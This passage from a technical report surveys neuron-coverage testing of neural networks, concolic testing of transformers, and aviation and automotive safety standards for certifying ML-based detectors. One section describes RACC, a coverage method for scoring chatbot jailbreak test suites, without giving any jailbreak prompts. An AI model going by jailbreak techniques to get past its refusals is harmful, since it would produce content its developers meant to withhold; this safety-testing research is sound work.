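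Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a criterion in 2023, Neural Coverage (NLC), that uses no thresholds or sections. For a layer of m neurons, it averages the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons:

NLC = (1/m²) Σ Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Two tests that give a neuron the values 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with values 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments, reordering the tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum,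 so it doesn't indicate when to stop testing. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, devised the competing surprise measures, but readers can check the variance calculation themselves.

### Coverage and faults in convolutional networks

Whether a few images can reach full neuron coverage, a common complaint about the measure, depends on the network and the threshold. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks.

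The more damaging criticism is that higher coverage is not associated with finding more faults. Dong, Zhang and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compares coverage with model quality, and coverage-guided attacks with ordinary gradient attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeats and extends that work, and finds that quality does not change steadily with coverage.

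Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, went further and found that test suites generated to increase neuron coverage exposed fewer defects, contained less natural images, and skewed the model's wrong answers towards a few classes. The images probably looked less natural because a neuron that real photographs rarely activate may respond only to odd images, so a generator that tries to activate it produces images unlike anything a camera would record.

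Li, Ma and colleagues suggest in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) why early papers reported that coverage-guided testing found so many errors. Adversarial images occur throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural images are sparse in it. A search that perturbs images to reach new sections will therefore find adversarial ones wherever it goes. The errors come from perturbing the images, which also raises the coverage score.

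Defenders of coverage criteria have two replies. One is to improve the metric. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) weight parts of the network by how much they matter to its decisions, and report that this helps to assess how semantically varied a test set is. The other reply is that coverage is meant to expose gaps in testing, while critics judge it by how well it predicts faults. If a test suite never activates a tenth of the neurons, engineers learn that it leaves part of the network untested, even if they doubt that a high score means much.

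The second reply is reasonable, but nobody can read n₄ the way a programmer reads an unexecuted line of code. The programmer can usually work out which input would reach the line, or why none can. Bound propagation could sometimes prove that no allowed image pushes a neuron above its threshold, in which case no test could cover it. But over a whole input domain, the bounds are usually far too loose to prove this.

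### What changes in a transformer

In the toy layer, every neuron has one value per test. In a standard vision transformer, each feed-forward unit has 197, one for each token, so the tester has to combine them or track each position separately. Suppose a sticker touches nine patches and raises a unit from 0 to 5 on those tokens only. The unit's maximum is 5, but its average over the image is 0.23. With a threshold of 0.25, the unit counts as active by its maximum but not by its average. The same choice arises in convolutional networks, where a channel has a value at every position and testers usually take the average.

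The older coverage definitions work poorly for attention weights. Softmax makes every weight positive, so at a threshold of zero every image activates all of them. At a threshold of 0.25, at most three weights in each row of the attention matrix can be active, because the row sums to one. The sign-sign criterion doesn't apply to attention weights because they never change sign.

Text is harder to cover because inputs differ in length. A 20-word sentence cannot activate anything at position 100, so a suite of short sentences scores poorly on a criterion that counts positions, even if the sentences are well chosen. A vision transformer that always receives 224-pixel images avoids this problem, but its size still makes coverage difficult. The smallest standard model has about 5.6 million attention weights, and dividing each weight's range into ten sections would create 56 million targets. Sign-sign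 coverage compares every pair of tests, so 5,000 tests form about 12.5 million pairs, and neurons must then be checked for each pair.

### Masking the words that don't matter

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, designed a criterion for transformers that includes attention weights. It extends k-multisection coverage as follows:

1. Treat every entry of every token's vector, after every layer, as a word neuron. Treat every attention weight, for each pair of positions in each head and layer, as an attention neuron. For BERT with 128 tokens, that makes about 1.3 million word neurons and 2.4 million attention neurons.
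2. Divide each neuron's range on the training data into sections.
3. Insert an extra layer behind the word embeddings, freeze the rest of the model, and train the new layer to switch off words and word pairs while the model keeps its original predictions. The result is one mask that marks the important words in the vocabulary and another that marks the important pairs.
4. Run the tests, and count a section as reached only if the word or pair that reached it is important.
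5. Add up the word sections and the attention sections, with a factor λ to balance them, and divide by the total with the same factor.

The method trims a test suite by going through the tests and dropping each one that does not raise the score by more than a set threshold. For example, after keeping "I liked the cabin crew," it drops "I liked this aircraft" because the second sentence activates the same attention sections.

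Sekhon and colleagues applied this to 23 kinds of test for film-review classifiers from CheckList, a tool that generates sentences from templates. On average, the suites shrank by 64% for BERT and 63% for RoBERTa, a similar model. The masks contributed almost nothing to this reduction, since the same procedure without them also cut the suites by 63%.

According to the paper's abstract, the method retains failing tests, but the tables report failure rates, which is a weaker result. With the best of ten thresholds chosen for each kind of test, the failure rate among the remaining tests rose by 13.8 percentage points for BERT and 7.3 for RoBERTa. In one case the rate went from 5% to 100%, which requires the filter to have discarded at least 94% of the suite. Averaged over the ten thresholds, the rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa. Deleting tests at random would leave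 the rate unchanged on average, so the filter did slightly worse than chance for RoBERTa.

A reduced test suite can have a higher failure rate than the full suite and still omit many of the failing tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests fail, and cutting the suite to 370 tests raises the failure rate from 10% to 11.55%. The smaller suite contains about 43 failing tests, so about 57 have been removed. A developer who wants a quick check before each release may accept that, but someone assembling evidence for a safety case should keep the full suite.

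Sekhon and colleagues also used the score to choose extra training sentences. This raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.22% to 90.41%, while randomly chosen sentences raised it to 90.45%. On a second task, which used pairs of questions, choosing by coverage beat random choice by 0.07 points. More encouragingly, on a benchmark that people had made harder in three rounds, the test sets had coverage scores of 0.175, 0.179 and 0.181 in order of difficulty, though the differences are small.

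### Neuron coverage on language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, tested seven coverage criteria on BERT, T5 and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They treated the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks and the feed-forward hidden units as neurons, and averaged each over the tokens. They excluded queries, keys, values and attention weights, so their results provide little evidence about criteria that measure activity inside attention.

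Their main experiment separates errors from novelty. They started with 5,000 sentences that the model classified correctly and added 5,000 attacked versions that it got wrong. Coverage rose, often a lot. Boundary coverage of BERT went from about 50% to about 70%. Then they added 5,000 harmless perturbations instead, changes of the same kind that left the answer correct. These are the increases in coverage, in percentage points:

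| Criterion | Encoder, harmless | Encoder, attacked | Decoder, harmless | Decoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 19.3 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Causal | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In Ren and colleagues' study, nearly all of the increase in boundary coverage came from the sentences being new rather than wrong. They put the average extra gain from errors at 0.32%, but the figures in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the differences are statistically significant, so coverage is somewhat sensitive to errors. In decoders, the extra gain is proportionally large for neuron coverage at the high threshold and for causal coverage, a 2023 criterion that measures how many of the cause-and-effect links between neurons the tests reveal. But a tester could not tell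 from a rising score whether the new tests had found faults.

The criteria were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original sentences with two suites built by repeatedly perturbing a small subset of them, one the same size and one larger. The original suite should score highest and the smaller repetitive one lowest. The criteria produced that order in 44 of 55 cases. For BERT, boundary coverage was 50% for the originals, 42% for the larger repetitive suite and 32% for the smaller. In a similar test of whether the suite contained a second class, they ordered the suites correctly in 30 of 33 cases. Most of the failures came from NLC and from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where BERT had already reached 100%.

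This supports the defenders' case that coverage can expose a narrow suite. However, the right order is an assumption that Ren and colleagues took from earlier studies, including the one that introduced NLC. Kim and colleagues object to judging criteria this way because coverage is not the same as diversity, and a more varied suite need not exercise more of the network. The suites here also differ so plainly that anyone could see it without access to the neurons.

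Coverage also helped to generate tests. Of 10,000 random changes to sentences, 1,589 produced errors. When the generator kept and further altered the sentences that raised neuron coverage, it found 1,604 errors. Boundary coverage gave 1,815, and three criteria together gave 2,045, 29% more than random changes. The comparison holds the number of sentences constant, but not the time. Computing the three criteria took about 265 seconds, and Ren and colleagues do not report how many more sentences the random generator could have tried in that time. Even so, this is some of the better evidence for coverage, and it is hard to reconcile with the negative results for convolutional networks.

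### Directions instead of neurons

Most of what changes inside a large model from one input to the next has nothing to do with the hazard under test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the relevant part. Their application is jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it should refuse. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, take the activations from its middle layers, and find the 64 directions in which those activations vary most. For a new prompt x with activation h(x), the score along direction vⱼ is

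fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where μ is the average activation over the 100 prompts. Six criteria then count, for example, how many directions the tests activate, how strongly, and in which combinations.

To see how well such criteria rank test suites, Wei and colleagues added different prompts to a basic suite of harmful requests. These are the average changes in coverage on one benchmark, over three chatbots:

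| Prompts added | Five neuron criteria | Six *RACC* criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Rephrased copies | +7.8% | +1.7% |
| Harmless requests | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +7.7% |

The neuron criteria score harmless requests more than twice as high as successful jailbreaks, although a safety test should score jailbreaks higher. *RACC* gets the order right, but it separates jailbreaks from ordinary harmful requests by only two points. Its 100 calibration prompts also come from the same benchmark as the tests, which gives it an advantage. It might give a test suite little credit for probing a kind of harm missing from those prompts.

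### Solving for the next test

Concolic (concrete and symbolic) testing computes new test inputs instead of guessing them. It runs a program on a concrete input while also keeping a symbolic formula for each variable. Suppose x is 2, the program computes a = x + 1, and it skips a branch that requires a > 5. A solver then finds a value that satisfies x + 1 > 5, such as x = 5, and the tool reruns the program with that value to take the skipped branch.

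Earlier tools chose branches to raise coverage. One of them, DeepConcolic, solves for an input that activates a new neuron, then checks whether the network's answer is wrong. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran DeepConcolic on a small convolutional network. It found errors for 94 of 100 images when it could alter many pixels heavily, but for only one of 100 when every pixel had to stay close to its original value. They report that activating new neurons was easy in both settings but often left the answer unchanged.

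Their own tool picks the branches that seem to influence the answer most. They rewrote attention in plain Python so that the tool could trace a transformer. Branches then appear in the softmax, where the program finds the largest score in each row before taking exponentials. The solver can't handle the exponentials, so the tool replaces each with its current value, which may cause it to miss errors. The errors it reports are real, because it reruns the original model on every input it finds.

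The two transformers classify small greyscale pictures of clothing and have 8,747 and 103,795 parameters. On the smaller one, the tool's guided search changed the answer for 67 of 100 images by altering a single pixel. Taking the branches in the order they arose worked for 65 but needed twice as many rounds. On the larger one, taking the branches in order changed 11 of 29 answers, while a version of the guided search that skipped slow constraints changed 7. Successful searches on this network took about 8 to 10 minutes per image on average, and some constraints grew past a gigabyte.

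These two networks are the only image transformers in the transformer studies described here. Neither has layer normalisation or residual connections, and the larger is more than 800 times smaller than the smallest standard vision transformer. All the coverage results for transformers come from text. The finding that novelty raises coverage about as much as errors do may well also hold for images, as Li and colleagues' argument about convolutional networks suggests, but this would need to be tested.

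### Covering the input domain

Testers can avoid the question of what counts as a neuron by measuring coverage of the inputs, and this measure stays the same when a transformer replaces a convolutional network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that criteria tied to a network's structure are burdensome when developers retrain it repeatedly. They also argue that tests give more assurance when engineers measure both structural and input coverage.

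The simplest coverage criterion starts from the operational design domain. Suppose a runway detector has to work in four kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting, on three runway surfaces and at five distances, which makes 180 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values from different conditions, such as fog with dusk or dusk with wet asphalt, to occur together in at least one test. Each image covers six of the 83 possible pairs, and 20 well-chosen images cover them all. Those 20 images would reveal a detector that always fails in fog at dusk, but they could miss one that fails only in fog at dusk on wet asphalt, because pairwise coverage doesn't require any image to combine all three.

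Input Domain Coverage, as Kim and colleagues describe it, derives its categories from data, so nobody has to think of them first. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them, turns each test image into a short list of latent values. The method then counts which combinations of those values the test suite covers. Kim and colleagues report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. As with certificates over a generator's inputs, the result depends on the training data, so a suite without wet runways can look complete if the autoencoder's training images had none.

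Engineers can also measure coverage by test outcomes. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), on machine-learning systems that control neurostimulation, lists the usual neuron criteria along with criteria that record which safety constraints the tests have violated. A high score on these safety criteria means that the tests are effective at finding violations and that the device can be unsafe in many ways.

Testing a combination once gives very little information about how often the model fails there. If engineers draw 300 images at random from real flights in fog at dusk and the detector gets all of them right, they can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%. Doing this for all 180 combinations takes 54,000 images, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about ten times as many. This kind of test puts a bound on the error rate, which the percentage of neurons covered does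 not. The bound holds only for images that resemble the sample, as with the guarantees of conformal prediction.

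## What safety standards ask, and where a certificate fits

The major safety standards for aircraft, cars and AI in general require evidence that a system performs well enough in the conditions it will meet, and manufacturers can mostly choose how to provide it. None of these standards requires a proof that a neural network is locally robust. A robustness certificate can be part of the evidence, but its value depends on several assumptions that the proof does not establish.

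In aviation, the main authorities are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The table shows where the most relevant documents stood in early December 2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Guidance, March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning | Proposed June 2026 |
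| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General rules on trustworthy AI | Proposed November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Developing aviation systems with machine learning | Draft industry standard |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy for AI safety assurance | Published 2024, not a rule |
| ISO 21448 | Cars: hazards that arise without a fault | Standard, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Cars: safety and AI | Specification, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural network robustness | Standard, 2023 |
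| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Technical report, 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Law, applied in phases |

Only the AI Act is binding law. EASA can make its guidance binding on a particular project by attaching a special condition to the approval, and according to its roadmap, it already does this. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on EASA's proposed general rules had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to each area of aviation. In August 2025, the ED-324 committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December.

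### What aviation asks for

Aviation standards require more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software or hardware a level based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept machine learning only at level C or below. The draft in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) has the same limit.

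This limit matters for vision systems. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing and the detection of runway incursions among the uses of AI in aviation. A detector that highlights the runway for a pilot who can also see it might qualify at level C or D. One that guides an automatic landing in fog would probably be at level A or B, where no certificate would currently make it acceptable.

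EASA also uses "robustness" differently from verification researchers. In its concept paper, it asks applicants to verify the trained model's *stability* under fluctuations such as sensor noise, and its *robustness* in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. Robustness tests should also include adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) similarly uses stability for small changes around the training data and robustness for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as unchanged output under specified perturbations. What this report calls local robustness is therefore mostly stability in aviation terms, and a "robustness certificate" may provide little evidence about how the model performs in adverse conditions such as snow.

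Stability has to hold across the whole ODD, including edge cases, and EASA wants the size of the perturbations to represent that domain, so an applicant could not choose ε = 1/255 just because the verifier can handle it. The paper calls formal methods "promising" as evidence of robustness but says that they appear "limited to local evaluations." It also suggests using optimizers to find adversarial images and retraining the model on them, which requires no proof. Those images could not appear in the test set, because for safety-related uses the test and training sets must share no data points.

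In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, tried formal methods on a neural network that estimated the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. The project's 2023 report, as summarized by EASA, found that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. Cofer adds that the project checked monotonicity, which could mean, for example, that more signs of damage never lengthen the estimated life. Such a property is easy to specify for a bearing, but nobody has an equivalent specification for recognizing a runway in an image.

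The data requirements are more detailed than anything EASA asks of proofs. Applicants must look for sensor errors, labelling mistakes and bias from relying on a single source, and trace every dataset back to its origin. They must also give a bound on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. EASA quotes a classical formula for this gap, which must stay below

√((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N),

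where N is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how many different patterns the model family can fit. If d is 86 million, one for each parameter of the smallest standard vision transformer, a gap below one percentage point would need about 11 trillion training images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to use and allows bounds from a test set instead. About 15,000 independent test images are enough for 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one point above the measured one, whatever the architecture.

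EASA asks for tests of every requirement but sets no target for neuron coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the structural coverage measures used for ordinary software lose their value for neural networks, because a single test can exercise every neuron to some degree. Criteria that count a neuron as covered only when its activation exceeds a threshold are harder to satisfy, but the evidence that they help find faults is mixed.

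### Pretrained transformers

None of these aviation documents requires a particular architecture. EASA asks applicants to describe their architecture and justify choices such as the model family and activation functions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements in the 2025 proposal as independent of technology.

Some training rules could still be hard to meet for vision transformers, because developers usually start from a pretrained model. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible and for an analysis of how it responds to changes in the data or the random starting weights. All the learning objectives in the concept paper apply when an applicant fine-tunes an existing model, but the publisher may have trained the original only once, on images the applicant can't obtain. The large differences Le and Cao found between random seeds suggest that one successful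 run would be weak evidence of reproducibility.

ED-324 will initially cover only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and then frozen before use. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their vision transformers on labelled images, so their method seems to fit. Many later vision transformers were trained first on unlabelled images, and an applicant would have to find out whether the standard allows this when the later training uses labels. The training method could therefore be a bigger obstacle to approval than the attention mechanism.

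### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. An early project was Collins Aerospace's small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the company classified the function as level D, documented its data, training and tests, and agreed with the FAA on how these could show compliance.

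The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses on the development process rather than the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, confidence, completeness of the data and sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input does). This could leave more room for certificates, since a Lipschitz constant or a verified output range measures the sensitivity of the model that will be deployed. But sensitivity is only one of the six characteristics the FAA lists, and the agency does not require a formal proof of it.

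The SAE International and EUROCAE committee behind ED-324 also stresses performance, describing safety in machine learning in its 2025 presentation as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance." Measured error rates fit both positions better than yes-or-no proofs do.

### Road vehicles

Older car safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A pedestrian detector can miss someone carrying a large umbrella without having such a fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of a function, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

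A certificate helps with a small part of this work. If a photograph shows a pedestrian in rain, the certificate shows that slight changes to its pixels will not make the detector miss that person. It cannot show that umbrellas are a problem if none of the photographs includes one. To find such problems, engineers need road tests, simulation and analysis of what might confuse the sensors.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies this thinking and ordinary functional safety to AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data throughout its life, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough. The specification leaves the choice of methods open, so a manufacturer can use proofs but has to explain what they contribute.

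Older standards give formal proofs a larger role than newer ones do. A draft from ISO/IEC (2025) on verifying AI systems lists ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, among those that recommend formal verification of safety-critical software. But that recommendation was meant for ordinary code and is hard to apply to a trained network, because engineers can't write an exact specification of, for example, a pedestrian.

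### General AI standards and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the standard closest to this report's subject. It explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It does not specify which systems need such a proof or how large the perturbation set should be, so a company can follow it and still prove something irrelevant to its product.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses how AI can fit into functional safety, including cases where existing standards are not enough for the AI component and the surrounding system has to limit the danger. It is a technical report, so it provides information for engineers but sets no requirements.

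Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial inputs and tampering with training data. The article does not mention formal proof, but it allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

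Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Neither timetable applies directly to runway or pedestrian detectors, because the Act leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own safety laws. But the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws, and EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to this obligation.

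### Qualifying the verifier

If a manufacturer relies on a proof, a regulator will also ask about the program that produced it. In aviation, a tool needs qualification when its output replaces or reduces other work and nobody checks that output. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools. Such a tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its results, but otherwise the qualification effort should match the risk.

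DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, has five qualification levels. A tool whose errors could enter the aircraft's software faces the strictest requirements. A verifier can miss an error in the network but cannot add one, so its requirements are lighter. For software at levels C and D, the lowest qualification level is enough even if the proofs replace other checks. At that level, the user must show that the verifier does what the project needs, but can do this without the developers' internal design documents.

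Qualifying an open-source verifier is therefore realistic, but the tests would have to be well chosen, because Marabou and auto_LiRPA both produced false proofs that ordinary benchmarks had not exposed. A convincing set of tests would include false properties with hidden counterexamples, on networks that contain the same attention, normalisation and pooling layers as the product.

The manufacturer could use a separate proof checker and qualify that instead of the verifier, but this is not yet possible for transformers because no available proof format covers a whole attention layer.

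### From a certificate to a safe system

Suppose a verifier proves that a vision transformer keeps its answer on a set of images. To conclude that the aircraft or car is safer, engineers need five further premises:

1. The perturbation set matches a real hazard.
2. The certified images represent the operational design domain.
3. The verified model is the one that runs.
4. An answer that stays the same was right in the first place.
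5. The wider system handles whatever the certificate leaves out.

For a runway detector, a pixel ball with ε = 1/255 describes slight sensor noise fairly well. More serious hazards include low sun, rain on the lens, snow over the markings and a taxiway that looks like a runway. For a pedestrian detector, they include dark clothing and a child half hidden by a parked car. No small change to the pixels of an earlier photograph would produce the half-hidden child.

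Some certificates come closer to real conditions. Masking protects against any sticker up to a stated size, anywhere in the image, and works with large vision transformers. This covers a real attack on road signs, but the published guarantees are for classifying an image, not for finding a person in a street. Other certificates cover a range of camera motions that match real movements of the aircraft, but the published proofs use small networks that are not transformers.

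A test set can include hundreds of images of fog and still represent fog badly if, for instance, they all come from one airport. Engineers first need to define the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) finds that EASA requires developers to define it but gives no further guidance on how to do so. The paper proposes its own method.

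Even an ideal test set leaves gaps between its images. If an aircraft approaches at 70 metres per second and its camera takes 30 frames a second, it moves 2.3 metres between frames. A certificate for camera shifts of up to 10 cm either way covers less than a tenth of that distance, and Durand and colleagues obtained such a certificate for only 16% of their runway images. For the images in between, certified accuracy on the test set is only a statistical estimate.

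EASA asks applicants to identify every conversion and optimization after training and check its effect on the model's behaviour. This includes quantization, rounding and the processing between camera and network. If that processing triples the image's contrast, sensor noise of one brightness step becomes three steps at the transformer's input. A certificate that covers one step of noise at the input then does not cover one step at the camera.

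ED-324 avoids part of this problem by treating the model and its data processing as a single unit, the machine learning constituent. A certificate for the transformer covers only part of that unit. Engineers could add the data processing to the network as extra layers and verify both together, as Cohen and colleagues did with rotations. The engineers would still have to show that the aircraft's computer performs the same calculation.

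A detector's answer can be stable and still wrong. Suppose a detector classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier can prove stability for 600 of those and for 30 of the 100 errors. The 30 stable errors can be identified from the test set's labels, but there are no labels in flight. At the same rates, 30 of every 630 answers with a stability certificate, or 4.8%, would be wrong. Some of these could be the most dangerous errors, such as mistaking a taxiway for a runway when it looks just like one from every nearby position.

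A detector must also locate the object correctly, so the proof has to show that the box around a pedestrian cannot shift from the road to the pavement.

If 60% of test images have certificates, the wider system must cope with frames like the other 40%. It usually can't tell which frames those are, because it can't compute certificates during an approach. Verifiers cannot handle a full-size vision transformer, and smoothing takes thousands of runs per image. The backup therefore has to work for every frame, including those that would have had a certificate.

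These premises show which part of the risk a certificate removes. An upper limit on the chance of a dangerous error is the sum of the chances that it comes from

- a change outside the perturbation set,
- an image without a certificate,
- a difference between the verified and deployed models,
- a stable wrong answer,

counting only cases where the wider system fails to catch the error. A valid certificate rules out a change of answer within its own set. Suppose glare, which the set does not include, blinds the detector on one approach in 1,000, and the backup misses one in 100 of those failures. Glare alone then causes one dangerous error in 100,000 approaches, and a larger certified pixel radius does nothing to reduce that number.

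### The case for relying on proofs

People who favour proofs point to the limits of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not sufficient for assurance. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Simulation can supply more hours, but someone must show that the simulator is accurate enough to reveal such rare failures.

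Ordinary aviation software meets this standard partly through careful design and review. Engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement, but they can't do this for the weights of a network, so they need another way to rule out unintended behaviour. A proof can rule it out for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody would think to test.

Formal verification has worked on small networks. Cofer describes how engineers used Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A failed proof attempt can still be useful, because the counterexample shows engineers what to fix.

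Cofer thinks that simple networks could eventually qualify even at level A. They would need a few well-defined numerical inputs, full learning assurance, and a justification that they have no unintended behaviour, for which he lists formal methods as one option. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the entire ODD into boxes and prove the property on each, so the proof also covers the inputs that testing would miss. But Cofer excludes networks that take images, and describes perception as both a strength of machine learning and the hardest part to verify.

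Proofs also have an advantage against attackers. A low error rate on random images is weak evidence that a model will withstand a sticker designed to cause an error. The masking proof holds for any sticker within the certified size, whatever its design. This is a strong reason to want certificates for a car, which anyone can approach with a printed pattern, even if other methods have to handle fog.

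### The case for testing, redundancy and monitors

People who rely on statistical testing can answer that the billion-hour target does not apply to the systems regulators currently accept. For a major failure (level C) on large aircraft, the target is about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, and showing this by testing takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft could log those hours in four months of continuous flying, or over a few years of normal service with the detector running but its output unused.

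Such tests use the whole system as it will operate, with its real camera, image processing and quantized transformer, and they count wrong answers directly. Engineers therefore don't need separate arguments that the deployed model matches the verified one or that its stable answers are right. They still need a sample that represents the ODD, and every update to the model may require new tests. The tests work equally well for transformers and convolutional networks, which is an advantage while verifiers for attention remain limited.

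For higher levels of safety, engineers can add a second system. If two detectors each miss the runway on one approach in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss it on one in a million. But if a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, such as fog, both miss it on about one approach in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Two vision transformers trained on the same photographs would probably share many failures. A camera and a radar should share fewer, though heavy rain can affect both.

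Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. This suits a runway detector because airports publish where their runways are, so a monitor can use the aircraft's navigation system to calculate where the runway should appear. If navigation is accurate to half a degree and the transformer places the runway three degrees to the left of the calculated position, the monitor rejects the answer. This check requires no proof about attention. However, if the system relies on satellite navigation to check its camera, the camera can't also be counted as protection against satellite navigation failure.

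Pedestrians are harder, because no map shows where they are. A radar or laser sensor can detect something in the road without recognizing it as a person, and the car can brake. But a guard that brakes for every plastic bag would also be dangerous, and one that distinguishes bags from people may itself need machine learning.

General-purpose monitors, which estimate whether an image resembles the training data, face a similar trade-off. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of frames raises a false alarm about every three seconds. Requiring several rejections in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response, and consecutive frames are too similar to count as independent evidence.

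The monitor also needs something safe to switch to. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. A separate program predicted where both routes would lead and chose between them. The team also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. A landing system might instead climb away and try again. A car can often slow down or stop, although stopping suddenly on a motorway is itself hazardous.

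Proofs are also useful in this arrangement. The program that compares routes and switches between them can be ordinary software with a precise specification, so engineers can verify it with established methods and develop it to a higher assurance level than the network. They would have to prove that it detects a bad route early enough for the backup to work, whatever the network proposes. This would prove that the flight path is safe only if the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.
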